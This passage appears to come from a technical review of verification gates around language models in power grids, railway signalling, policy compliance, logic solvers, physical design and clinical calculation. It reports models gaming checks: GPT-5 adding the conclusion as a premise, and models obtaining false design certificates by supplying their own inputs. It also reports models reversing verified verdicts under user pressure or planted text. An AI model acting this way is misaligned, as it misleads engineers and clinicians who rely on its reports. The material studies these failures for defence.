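This can hide an overload. Suppose one substation draws 500 MW and another draws 100 MW, and each depends on a single line that can carry 400 MW. If the twin divides the total equally, each substation draws 300 MW and both lines are at 75% of their limits. In reality, the first line is at 125%. The assistant would report no violations, and an auditor could trace that result through every step without finding a mistake in the calculation.

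Mylonas and colleagues disclose this method and distinguish a result's physical validity from its source. Another grid operator could connect a more detailed network to the same layer. But an operator who sees "75%" with a unit, a time and a solver's name may well mistake it for a measurement of the real line.

Rafy (2026) measured how much a faulty grid model can weaken TwinGridShield, a gate that tests each proposed action on a model of the grid and blocks it if the result would break a limit. In the main test, a random generator stood in for a language model under attack and proposed 421 unsafe actions on a 14-bus network. The gate blocked them all. But the gate and the scoring program used the same grid model, so, as Rafy points out, this result shows only that the code follows its own rules.

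He then made the two differ. When the true load at each bus was up to 20% above or below the measured value, the gate accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the true limit of every line was 20% below the one in the model, it accepted 30.09%. The error in the limits probably had a larger effect because it was always in the same direction, whereas errors in the loads can partly cancel out. A line at 90% of its overstated limit is really at 112.5% of its true limit. In the example of the two substations, the twin understates the larger load by 40%, well outside the range that Rafy tested.

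One of the Greek assistant's tools predicts whether the next day's grid will pass N−1 screening. It uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees learned from past examples. The tool always returns the same prediction for the same inputs, and the layer can trace that prediction like any other result. But the tool is not a solver, so a gate has no balance equations to check its prediction against.

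Leskovec, Mylonas and Kenda (2025), in *Active Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment*, tested an earlier classifier of this kind on the same 35-bus network and found it was right in about 91.7% of cases. The newer version's accuracy may differ because it uses different inputs and stricter voltage limits. Unlike with the wind forecasts discussed earlier, a solver can replace this prediction with a slower calculation. Removing each of the 46 lines in turn for all 24 hours of a day takes 1,104 power flows. This would eliminate the classifier's errors, but the forecast of load and generation would still be uncertain.

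### Approval without an operator

In the benchmark, the test program approved the model's proposals in place of a human operator and checked that the right action followed. The tests showed that expired and reused tokens do not work. They could not show whether an operator would read the prompt, understand it and refuse when necessary. That would require other evidence about how people behave when asked to approve actions.

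In three runs of the main campaign, the user asked for a simulation with two lines out of service, but the model proposed one with only a single line out. The token correctly tied the approval to that proposal, so the approval rule held. However, losing one line is usually a milder test than losing two, so the result could have been falsely reassuring. Only a person who compared the approval prompt with the original request would have caught the error.

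The tests also involved little danger because the gated actions were simulations and forecasts, which may store results or send notifications but don't affect the grid. If the approval gate had failed, it would have wasted some computing time or left an unwanted record. Under Rojas and colleagues' distinction, the assistant has no write tool that can operate a switch or change a generator's output.

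For real commands, the gate would also have to block any action the operator refused. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows built with n8n, a tool for linking online services, and compared what happened after an approval and after a refusal. In four of 59 workflows, the action went ahead after a refusal. Three of these did not check the person's answer, and the fourth followed the path for refusals but then recorded the request as "Approved".

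A command can also become unsafe between approval and execution. In another of their tests, an agent was allowed to transfer money only if a set reserve would remain in the account. A second payment reduced the balance before the transfer ran, so the condition no longer held. The transfer still went ahead in all four cases where the user had approved it.

The Greek assistant's token has the same limitation, because the layer ties it to the tool and its arguments but not to the state of the grid. A five-minute delay makes no difference to a simulation of 6 pm yesterday. But if the operator approves a command to open line 12, another line could trip before the command runs, and opening line 12 could then overload the remaining lines. Before executing such a command, the layer would need to retest it on the current state of the grid, as TwinGridShield does, and ask the operator again if the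 result has changed.

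## Checking railway signalling data against formal rules

The Greek assistant works on measurements that change every hour, but railway signalling also depends on data that engineers enter before a line opens and that then governs trains for years. The European Train Control System (ETCS) shows drivers their maximum permitted speed in the cab and brakes the train if they exceed it. *Formalization and Validation of Safety-Critical Requirements* (2010) explains that information reaches the train through balises (beacons fixed to the track) and a continuous radio link.

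The data give the position and identity of each balise, the distance to the next group of balises, the slope of the track and the speed limit on each stretch. They also set the movement authority, which is how far the train may go. The onboard computer uses this information to work out when to brake. Suppose a train travelling at 160 km/h can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared on level track. It needs about 1,410 m to stop there, but about 1,960 m on a 2% downhill slope. If the data describe that slope as level, the computer will start braking about 550 m too late, safety margins aside.

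### A typing error at La Milesse

In December 2019 a French high-speed train changed tracks at La Milesse at 165 km/h, over points that are safe only up to 100 km/h. The cab display had shown a limit of 170. Nobody was hurt. BEA-TT's official accident report, *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), attributes the incident to a typing error. A technician had spent a month copying the line's paper plans into a file and had entered 170, the usual limit for such crossovers on French high-speed lines.

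Two people checked the entry against the plans and missed the error, although the checkers found 33 others in the same control centre's data. The next manual check compared later data with the typed file instead of the plans, and an automated check relied on that manual check's output, so both confirmed only that the wrong number had been copied accurately. Simulator tests then checked that the system sent the stored speed, but not whether that speed was right.

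BEA-TT recommended that the manufacturer, Hitachi Rail STS, look into formal methods, which use mathematical logic to prove that data satisfy stated properties. Parts of the industry already used them. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that people once spent more than six months checking 100,000 items of railway data against 1,000 rules. Automation, which began in 2003, cut this to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules formally.

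### One rule and three balises

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind at CLEARSY, a French engineering company. B is a method for developing provably correct software, but the pipeline uses only its mathematical notation for sets, logic, relations and arithmetic. A converter writes track data from CLEARSY's ETCS simulator to a structured file. A solver then searches the file for violations of each rule. It returns "OK", "KO" with a counterexample, or "NONE" if the data contain nothing that the rule applies to. Without "NONE", a rule about equipment that the line doesn't have would appear to have passed.

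One of the rules requires balises that belong to the same group, and lie on the same stretch of track, to be at least 5 m apart. In symbols, it can be written as

∀ b, c ∈ Balises: b ≠ c ∧ group(b) = group(c) ∧ edge(b) = edge(c) ⇒ |pos(b) − pos(c)| ≥ 5

Here an edge is a stretch of track between two network nodes, and pos is the distance in metres from the start of the edge. Suppose a group has three balises at 100.0, 105.5 and 109.2 m. The gaps between the pairs are 5.5, 3.7 and 9.2 m, so the solver returns KO and identifies the second and third balises. The residual is 1.3 m, and moving the third balise to 110.5 m would remove it.

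If the edge ended at 107 m, the third balise would be 2.2 m along the next edge, and the rule would not compare it with the second. The solver would return OK, although the two balises would still be 3.7 m apart. CLEARSY has not yet written the distance rules that follow the track from one edge to the next.

Lecomte and Germain ran 42 rules on a dataset with planted errors. In about five minutes, the solver returned 28 OK, 7 KO and 7 NONE, and every KO matched a planted error. They had run only three rules on a database without planted errors, for a single-track line with six balises, and all three passed. The solver had therefore found only planted errors so far. All the data came from CLEARSY's own demonstration scenarios, not from a customer's railway.

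### Claude as a toolmaker, and the planned assistant

So far, the language model has only helped build the pipeline. Anthropic's Claude drafted the rules and helped write the software that reads and converts the data. Lecomte and Germain found that it sped up the work but also made plausible-looking errors, such as confusing positions measured along one edge with positions measured along the whole line.

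The paper's main example of a successful check is a simulator scenario that Claude wrote. The file was well formed, but the simulator did not load it because it lacked the required digital fingerprints. The example is therefore weak evidence that the pipeline would block a dangerous speed or distance.

People review what the solver can't check. A signalling engineer checks that each clause of the ETCS specification has a matching rule, and a specialist in the B notation checks that each rule's formula means the same as its clause. Others review the converted data and the counterexamples, since a KO may come from a bad rule rather than bad data. CLEARSY already required a second engineer to review rules written by people. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many of Claude's drafts the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took, so it isn't clear how much time the model saves.

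The assistant for signalling engineers is still a design. An engineer would ask, "Which balise groups violate the minimum-distance rule?" The model would query the database and propose an edit, such as moving the third balise to 110.5 m. The solver would test the affected rules before the system saved the edit, and the engineer would confirm it. CLEARSY still has to build a log that pairs each proposal with its result, and the functions that let the model start the solver and explain a failed rule. The model's existing tools can change entries in the simulator's database, but the simulator checks a scenario when it reloads it, after the edit.

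Another possible source of error is the choice of which rules to recheck. Moving a balise may also change the distance to the next group, which is recorded separately in the data. If the system rechecked only the 5 m rule, it could save a layout with a wrong linking distance. Each rule took between 7 and 11 seconds on the planted dataset, so all 82 that CLEARSY has written would take roughly 10 to 15 minutes. The assistant could check the obviously affected rules immediately and run the full set before anyone uses the data.

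### Wrong rules and missing rules

Lecomte and Germain count 147 rules in the ETCS specifications they studied. The track data are sufficient to check 43 of these. The other 104 concern matters such as the detailed content of balise messages, the behaviour of the onboard computer and operating procedures. CLEARSY has written 22 of the 43 checkable rules, so a clean report covers only a small part of the specification. CLEARSY's other 60 rules cover engineering practice and the internal consistency of the data.

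Such a count reveals a missing rule but not a wrong one. The solver works in hundredths of a metre, so the 5 m limit has to appear as 500. If a drafter writes 5, the rule requires a gap of only 5 cm, and the balises 3.7 m apart pass. Early drafts of the distance rules did contain scaling errors. CLEARSY's version also orders each pair by position to avoid testing it twice. If a drafter expressed that order as "strictly less than", the rule would skip two balises entered at the same position, even though that is the worst possible violation.

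A weak rule would also fail to catch the error at La Milesse. One of CLEARSY's rules requires every speed in the profile to be positive, and 170 is positive. To catch the error, a rule would have to compare the speed with the limit for those points, and take that limit from the plans. If the rule used the typed file as its reference instead, 170 would have passed the check even with a perfect solver.

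Reviewers can test a rule with one case just inside the limit and one just outside, such as gaps of 5.00 and 4.99 m. This would expose the scaling error, but not a misread clause if the same person or model wrote both the rule and the test. Someone else therefore still has to compare the rule with the original specification.

### Turning a written policy into checks

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often rules drafted by a language model are wrong. Their system turns a company's written policy into a verification gate for an AI agent's tool calls, and they tested it on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The model reads the policy five times and expresses each clause using conditions that engineers defined in advance. Ordinary code then rejects or repairs rules that cannot work, and a majority vote removes those that appear in too few readings.

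The airline policy produced 79 candidate rules, of which 10 were kept, and the shop's produced 53, of which 5 were kept. Most of the others were merged as duplicates, 42 for the airline and 45 for the shop, because the model had read each policy five times. The code and the vote rejected the remaining 27 airline candidates and 3 shop candidates.

Some of the defects would have stopped the service altogether. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, but the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a separate set of candidates, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

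Other rules run but have the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. A railway team could similarly run each new rule on data from a line already in service. If the data violates the rule almost everywhere, the rule is probably wrong.

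With the gate in place, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 but completed at least as many tasks. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. As with the railway, the gate gives no warning about a clause that has no rule.

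Yu and colleagues scored these violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. For the airline, the handwritten rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made in the original conversations. But at least four of those refusals were wrong, because both sets of rules blocked cabin upgrades on basic economy flights. The policy bars changes to these flights but allows a passenger to upgrade the cabin and keep the same flights. As at La Milesse, the check missed the error because its reference contained the same error.

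### Fixed code or a language model as the checker

A language model can also do the checking by reading the conversation and judging each proposed change. Yu and colleagues built such a checker for the airline. It needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and raised their average length from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The compiled gate needed no model calls and took about 3 millionths of a second per decision. The gate is far faster than the railway solver because each decision involves one action and a few stored facts rather than a whole track layout.

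Task success did not differ significantly between the two. But when the checker was a local model, the agent completed only 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the gate. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show which checker prevented more violations.

In an audit of the handwritten rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of 160 changes and disagreed with the rules on 77. Based on the transcripts, the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules were wrong in 3. For example, the model decided that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" from the customer covers several changes.

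But when the model had the full policy, it also objected to 14 changes under clauses that the handwritten rules did not cover. This suggests using fixed code to make each decision and a language model to look for missing rules beforehand. A person would then decide whether to add each suggested rule to the gate.

### Gaps that remain when the gate is sound

Even a complete and correct set of rules can't prevent every failure. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It points out that a sound gate guarantees only that an approved action satisfies the rules in its model. The action can still go wrong because of stale evidence, conditions outside the model, defects in the checker or equipment that fails to carry it out.

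*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes how a signalling computer for a Welsh railway line restarted in 2017 without loading its temporary speed restrictions. The signallers' screen showed them as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. The designers had relied on signallers reading the screen as an independent check, but a single fault affected both the upload and the display. A gate that reads its data from such a display would approve the wrong state even if all its rules were correct.

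Thirty rules in CLEARSY's own catalogue involve conditions outside the model and need a simulation of the onboard computer. A train can respond unsafely to a track layout that satisfies every rule about distances.

Checkers have faults too. CLEARSY's solver relies on ProB, a program whose developers tested it against more than 500 mathematical laws. Bendisposto, Krings and Leuschel (2014), in *Who watches the watchers*, report that these tests exposed one fault in ProB's parser and two in the compiler beneath it. One compiler fault could turn a set with one member into an empty set, which matters because a rule about every member of a set passes automatically when the set is empty. The developers also planted four faults in ProB to test their methods. The laws caught three, and the unit tests caught two, including the one that the laws missed. Comparing results with those of earlier versions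 caught none.

The European railway software standard accounts for such faults by classifying tools. CLEARSY's solver is certified as T2, the class for tools that can miss a defect but cannot introduce one into the system. A language model that edits track data seems to fit the stricter class T3, for tools whose output can become part of the safety system. The certificates described in the next section can reduce the need to trust a solver, but they do not help if the data are wrong.

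Equipment can fail after every check has passed. A balise may be in the right place in the database but broken on the track, or a crew may have installed it 2 m from its recorded position. Bilal and colleagues therefore want operators to introduce changes in stages, watch the results and have a way to reverse the changes. None of the 13 working systems they examined had been tested through the whole sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and reversal.

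Tests on the real track, if carried out, can also catch errors that earlier checks missed. In April 2017 a test train was due to use the La Milesse crossover at full speed under ETCS, but it stayed on its original track and the test reports did not mention the change. The wrong speed limit was discovered more than two years later, after the driver of the passenger train reported that the crossing had thrown the barman off balance.

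## What a certificate guarantees in logic problems and physical design

Certifying algorithms reduce the need to trust a solver such as CLEARSY's, because each result comes with a certificate that a simple checker can confirm. But if a language model writes the solver's input formula and the report on its result, the certificate does not guarantee that either is correct.

### From question to answer

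Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a safety property always holds. They describe the path to the answer as a chain:

question q → formula φ → verdict v and certificate c → certificate check → answer a

In the translation step, the model turns the question into a logical formula. A solver then decides whether the formula is satisfiable ("sat") or not ("unsat"). A formula is satisfiable if some combination of true and false values for its variables makes it true. The certificate for "sat" is one such combination, which the checker tries. For "unsat", the certificate can be a proof, or the checker can try every combination if the formula is small. In the reporting step, the model turns the verdict into an answer for the user.

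Huang and Deng define a separate kind of faithfulness for each stage:

- **Formalization:** φ leads to the same verdict as the formula the user intended.
- **Verdict:** v is the correct verdict for φ.
- **Narration:** the conclusion in a is the one that follows from v.

The certificate guarantees only the second. The first definition is also lenient, since even a wrong formula counts as faithful if it produces the right verdict.

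### One formula and two wrong answers

Suppose a boiler has two relief valves, A and B, and an engineer asks whether at least one is always open. Let x mean that A is open and y that B is open. The control logic requires x ∨ y (x or y). The solver looks for a counterexample, a state that obeys the control logic although both valves are closed:

(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If x is true, ¬x is false; if y is true, ¬y is false; and if both are false, x ∨ y is false. The verdict is therefore "unsat", meaning no counterexample exists, so at least one valve is always open. Huang and Deng use the same formula, without the boiler example.

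Suppose the control logic allows an exception during maintenance. With m for maintenance, the rule becomes m ∨ x ∨ y, and a counterexample has m true and both valves closed. If the model overlooks the exception, it sends the solver the earlier formula. The solver returns "unsat", the certificate passes, and the engineer reads that a valve is always open, even though both can be closed during maintenance.

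The model's report can also be wrong when the formula is right. Suppose there is no exception, and the solver correctly returns "unsat", which in this test means that the two valves can't both close. The model might take "unsatisfiable" to mean that the design fails to satisfy the safety requirement, and report that both valves can close. The engineer would then look for a fault that doesn't exist. The reverse mistake, reading "sat" as "requirement satisfied", would hide a real fault.

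If 95% of translations and 98% of reports are right, and the errors are independent, about 93% of answers are right at both steps (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931). A perfect solver with a perfect certificate can't raise that figure. The independence assumption matters little here, because the figure is 93% if the two kinds of error never fall on the same question and 95% if every reporting error falls on a mistranslated question. Halving the translation errors would raise the product to about 95.6%, while halving the reporting errors would raise it only to 94.1%.

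### Misreported verdicts

Huang and Deng isolated the reporting step by giving five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the correct formula and a verified verdict. The formulas had 8 or 10 variables, so the checker could try all 256 or 1,024 combinations. The prompt explained what each verdict meant for the property, and the model had to end its explanation by stating the verdict and the conclusion.

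Without misleading input, 236 of 240 reports (98.3%) had the correct conclusion, and the four incorrect ones all came from Llama 3.1. But the task was easy, because there were only two possible answers and the prompt included instructions for choosing between them.

In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of runs, Qwen 2.5 in 23% and Gemma 3 in 17%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss never did. DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the formulas itself and ran out of time. An operator who is sure of a wrong answer could unintentionally put the same pressure on a model.

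Huang and Deng also planted misleading text in the formula or beside the verdict, as might happen if part of the input came from an outside document. The models then reached the wrong conclusion in 61% of reports. The model that had resisted the user, gpt-oss, did worst, at 91%. In more than half of the wrong reports, the model restated the solver's verdict correctly but drew the opposite conclusion, so a gate that compared only the verdicts would have accepted them. A warning in the prompt reduced the overall rate to 14%, but planted text written to counter the warning raised it to 43% in the worse of two versions.

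Huang and Deng have ordinary code, rather than the model, state the conclusion. The code displays "the property holds" for "unsat" and "the property fails" for "sat". They prove that this reduces the rate of reversed conclusions to zero, provided the formula is faithful, because the conclusion no longer depends on anything the model writes. They also prove that any check that catches every reversed conclusion must work out the correct one, so the system could display that instead. The engineer who writes the code must still match each result to the right conclusion, and the model's explanation can contradict the conclusion if the system displays both.

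A fixed sentence is enough for a yes-or-no answer, but some certificates contain much more. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) used certificates about financial compliance procedures, such as a path of steps that leads into an endless loop. One language model explained each certificate in words, a second reconstructed the certificate from the explanation alone, and code compared the result with the original. The best of 16 pairings used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles and introduced no false facts in 76.1% of 420 cases. The models misspelt the names of steps, left steps out of long lists, or put steps in the wrong part of the certificate, such as the loop instead of the path leading into it. In some failures, the second model may have misread a correct explanation.

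A small network that Rodriguez and colleagues trained for this task scored 90.0%, partly because it can copy names directly from the certificate. For some types of certificate, the system also tried 37 settings and kept the explanation from which it could recover the most facts, an advantage the language models lacked. With a single setting for every certificate, it scored 61.7%.

Templates would have been more reliable than the network for the 12 types of certificate in the test. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that templates are faithful by construction, and the 48 templates they used to produce the network's training texts already covered all 12 types. They consider templates too rigid because someone has to write new ones for each type of certificate.

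### Misstated questions

Code can prevent many reporting errors because it can use the solver's output. Translation errors are harder to catch because code has no such record of what the user meant.

Mathematicians face this problem with Lean, a program that checks proofs. An AI system called Aristotle produced a proof for one of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Lean checked it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked an online forum whether the proof was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to confirm that the formal statement of the problem was correct.

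*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such statements are wrong by having several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could read Lean's error messages and try again. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but human reviewers found that at least 23.8% of the 227 were well formed but had the wrong meaning. The error messages helped the agent write valid Lean, but nearly half of the gain came from translations that failed the check on meaning.

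Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which together made 454 translations. An automatic judge rejected 54 that Lean had accepted, but a closer review found real errors in only four of these. Some translations the judge accepted may also be wrong, since human reviewers had confirmed only about 96% of accepted translations from earlier systems. Even so, the 95% in the calculation above is plausible for these models on textbook mathematics.

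Other subjects, such as law, are less precise. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), five models turned legal questions into solver code, and between 25.5% and 63.2% of the resulting classifications were wrong.

Review can miss small changes in meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, which the models had to translate into Lean and prove. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that reviewed the translation missed the error.

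When models translated and proved in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic tendency to distort the translation to get a proof. The models usually reported failure instead. The researchers then split the work into two stages and told the model to keep its translation fixed while proving. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In most of the cases the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself, which makes a proof valid but worthless. Comparing the two stages exposes this error but not DeepSeek-R1's usual one, which was to mistranslate at the start and then keep that translation.

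### Comparing several translations

If a sentence has two reasonable readings, independent translations may disagree. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used this to check 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine for ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, and a solver looked for any machine state that one translation allowed and another prohibited. Twelve of the requirements had more than one meaning. For example, some translations of a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40 °C included the endpoints and others excluded them, so they disagreed about whether a machine could run at exactly 40 °C.

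The model then reworded the twelve requirements until all the translations agreed. This shows that the new wording is clearer, but not that the machine's designers meant to include 40 °C, so someone who knows what they meant has to approve the wording. Translations can also agree because they share a mistake.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar check. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that several language models translate a chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver tests the result against a company's rules. If too few models agree to meet a threshold set by the customer, the system reports that the translation is ambiguous. A "valid" result covers only what the models managed to translate. In AWS's example, a student claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to hand in homework late. The claim may pass if the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake.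 The system should list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such parts as a warning.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translations without using a second language model. A parser with a handwritten English grammar lists the possible readings of each sentence, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. On three sets of reasoning puzzles, with translations by small models, every answer that passed this check was correct. But the system answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, because it does not answer a puzzle if any sentence is unconfirmed.

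On the first set, a system without the gate answered 76.5% of all questions correctly, and about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. The gate therefore eliminated the wrong answers but left only a third as many right ones. That may be worthwhile in a safety-critical setting, as long as users have another way to get an answer.

The gate also accepts readings that are grammatical but unlikely. In a separate test, five of the translations it accepted were equivalent to reading "Some valve is not closed" as "No valve is closed." For a benchmark of open Erdős problems, the research group Epoch AI instead had the mathematician Tom Bloom review every statement its software had translated, and a proof checker did the remaining checks.

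### Physical designs and forged certificates

In physical design, a model can also obtain a valid certificate by changing the problem. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) presents PHACT, a system meant to prevent this. The language model proposes a design, and an engine made of ordinary code based on published equations tests it. If the design fails, the engine reports which condition it missed and by how much, and the model can try again. The outcome is "certified", "impossible", or, if the goal lies outside the engine's equations, "unknown".

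What they call the structural contract sorts every quantity into one of three kinds. Bound quantities come from the user's goal, and the model can't change them. The model chooses the free quantities. The engine computes the derived quantities, including the one it certifies. Suppose a user wants an electronic filter with a cutoff frequency of 1,000 Hz and already has a capacitor of 100 nanofarads. The cutoff frequency is

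f = 1 / (2πRC)

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. The capacitance and the target frequency are bound, R is free and f is derived. If the model proposes 1,500 ohms, the engine calculates 1,061 Hz and rejects the design. At 1,592 ohms, the frequency is right.

One of their test goals shows why the inputs need to be bound. When two black holes orbit each other, the frequency of their gravitational waves rises at a rate that depends on a combination of their masses called the chirp mass:

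M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

The goal was to verify a chirp mass of 50 solar masses for two black holes of 36 and 29 solar masses. The true value is 28.1, so the system should refuse. But if the engine lets the model supply the masses, the model can submit two of about 57.4, which have a chirp mass of 50. The engine then certifies a correct calculation for the wrong pair of black holes. Under the contract, the engine takes the masses from the goal, and the model cannot replace them.

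Vyas and Stoev tested five kinds of task: sizing drone rotors, designing DNA strands that stay joined at a given temperature, checking chirp masses, designing filters, and formulating drug nanoparticles that don't clump. Each kind had ten feasible goals and five impossible ones.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible goals met without the engine | 26 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
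| Feasible goals certified with the engine | 44 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| False certificates when the model could supply the values to certify | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| False certificates under the contract | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

They also ran three impossible chirp-mass goals repeatedly with Gemini, which obtained false certificates in 19 of 45 trials without the contract and in none of 45 with it. The contract's design is stronger evidence than these counts, because the model cannot write the certified value or the inputs that the goal fixes. The trials mainly test whether the code implements the contract correctly.

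Under the contract, neither of the two models tested obtained a false certificate. A third model, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ran only without the contract. It also obtained no false certificates, but only because it never reached a verdict in 25 trials. Vyas and Stoev wrote all the goals themselves, and both work for the company that funded the study.

Useful output still depended on the model. Gemini's six misses were two timeouts, three runs in which it stopped without a verdict, and one feasible drug formulation that it declared impossible. After the engine's correction, Llama often wrote the right value in a sentence but did not submit it for certification.

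The wrongly rejected formulation also shows that "impossible" is a weaker verdict than "certified". PHACT labels a goal impossible when several different attempts fail for the same physical reason, but those failures do not prove that no design exists.

When Gemini worked without the engine, its answers to 7 of the 25 impossible goals passed when the engine checked them afterwards. That number fell to 2 when the prompt allowed Gemini to answer "impossible", and it was also 2 when Gemini had the engine but not the contract. On this measure, a checker that the model could mislead was no better than allowing the model to refuse, although Gemini also rejected 4 feasible goals when it was allowed to refuse.

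The contract doesn't prevent translation errors, such as setting a mass to 92 instead of 29. A certificate covers only the engine's equations. The theory behind the drug formulations leaves out some forces between particles in water, so a certified formulation may still clump in the laboratory.

### When a language model is worth adding

Vyas and Stoev also tried a plain solver without a language model on the two tasks where a formula gives the answer directly. It certified all seven filters and all seven chirp masses. In the main test, Llama with the engine met only five of the ten feasible filter goals. For a task like this, a form with two input fields that applies the formula is more reliable than a conversation with a language model.

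They conclude that the model contributes two abilities, taking requests in ordinary language and working across five fields without a separate solver for each. The second is unproven because they didn't compare the model with a simple search program on the harder tasks. No formula directly gives a DNA sequence that meets two conditions at once, but the engine can score any sequence, so an ordinary search program could use those scores too. Gemini needed about two attempts on average, which is impressive given that a strand of 20 bases has over a trillion possible sequences. For drug formulations, its first proposal usually passed because many formulations are acceptable, and a random guess might often pass as well.

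Detailed feedback helped Gemini only where it could not easily work out the correction itself. On the DNA task, a report that gave the input to change and its new value reduced the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.7. Detailed feedback made little difference for filters or drug formulations.

Hall and Eiers found a larger effect with 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. Claude's accuracy was 55.4% without feedback, 80.0% when the feedback listed the requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when the feedback also included a counterexample. But the solver that found the counterexamples could probably have answered the questions itself by testing each possible action against the requirements.

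A language model is more useful when solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's examples are a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm that a computer can test with little computation. For general statements, it asks for proofs that Lean can check. In these cases the model does work that no standard solver can do, and a poor proposal wastes only computing time. *Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with solvers, argues that language models also let formal checkers handle more problems by translating them, but that a sound checker should still make the final check.

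For routine calculations, the remaining advantage of a language model is that users can ask in ordinary language. This advantage depends on how varied the requests are, since the rule-based router in the Greek tests interpreted simple requests about as well as the language model did. Forms also allow errors, such as the mistyped speed limit at La Milesse. A system can have the model fill in the form and the user check the entries before the solver runs. In the boiler example, if the model left a box marked "exceptions" empty, the engineer would have a chance to notice that the maintenance rule was missing.

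## Calculating clinical scores and drug doses

Doctors and pharmacists already use online calculators, such as those on MDCalc, for kidney function, heart risk and drug conversions, typing in a few values from the patient's record. A language model could find those values in the notes and pass them to the calculator. Researchers have tested this on benchmark cases, old records and simulated patients, but none of the studies described here used it to treat anyone.

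### From kidney function to dose

The kidneys remove many drugs from the blood, so a patient with weak kidneys may need a smaller dose. Clinicians estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives the creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × s / (72 × creatinine)

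Weight is in kilograms, creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and s is 1 for men and 0.85 for women.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example of an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall, weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4. His creatinine clearance is 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.2 mL/min. The calculator uses his actual weight because it is below the ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg. For a heavier man, it would use an adjusted weight, the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess.

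Suppose a drug's label sets the dose at 100 mg a day, or 50 mg if clearance is below 30. This man should get 50 mg. But if the model uses a creatinine of 1.1 from an earlier admission, the calculated clearance is 32.1 and his dose doubles. The arithmetic is correct, and 32.1 is believable for a man of 87.

### Early tests, with and without calculators

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on 1,047 cases covering 55 popular clinical calculators. Each case had a patient note, a question and an answer that people had reviewed. Thirty-six of the calculators used equations, and 19 added up points for criteria such as age or medical history. Point scores and dates had to match exactly, while other results could be up to 5% off.

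GPT-4 did best. It was right in 20.8% of cases when it answered directly, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. Without the example, more than half of the errors came from using the wrong formula or scoring rules.

A final answer can be correct even when one of the steps behind it is wrong. When *From Scores to Steps* (2025) graded the formula, the inputs and the arithmetic separately on a cleaned version of the benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

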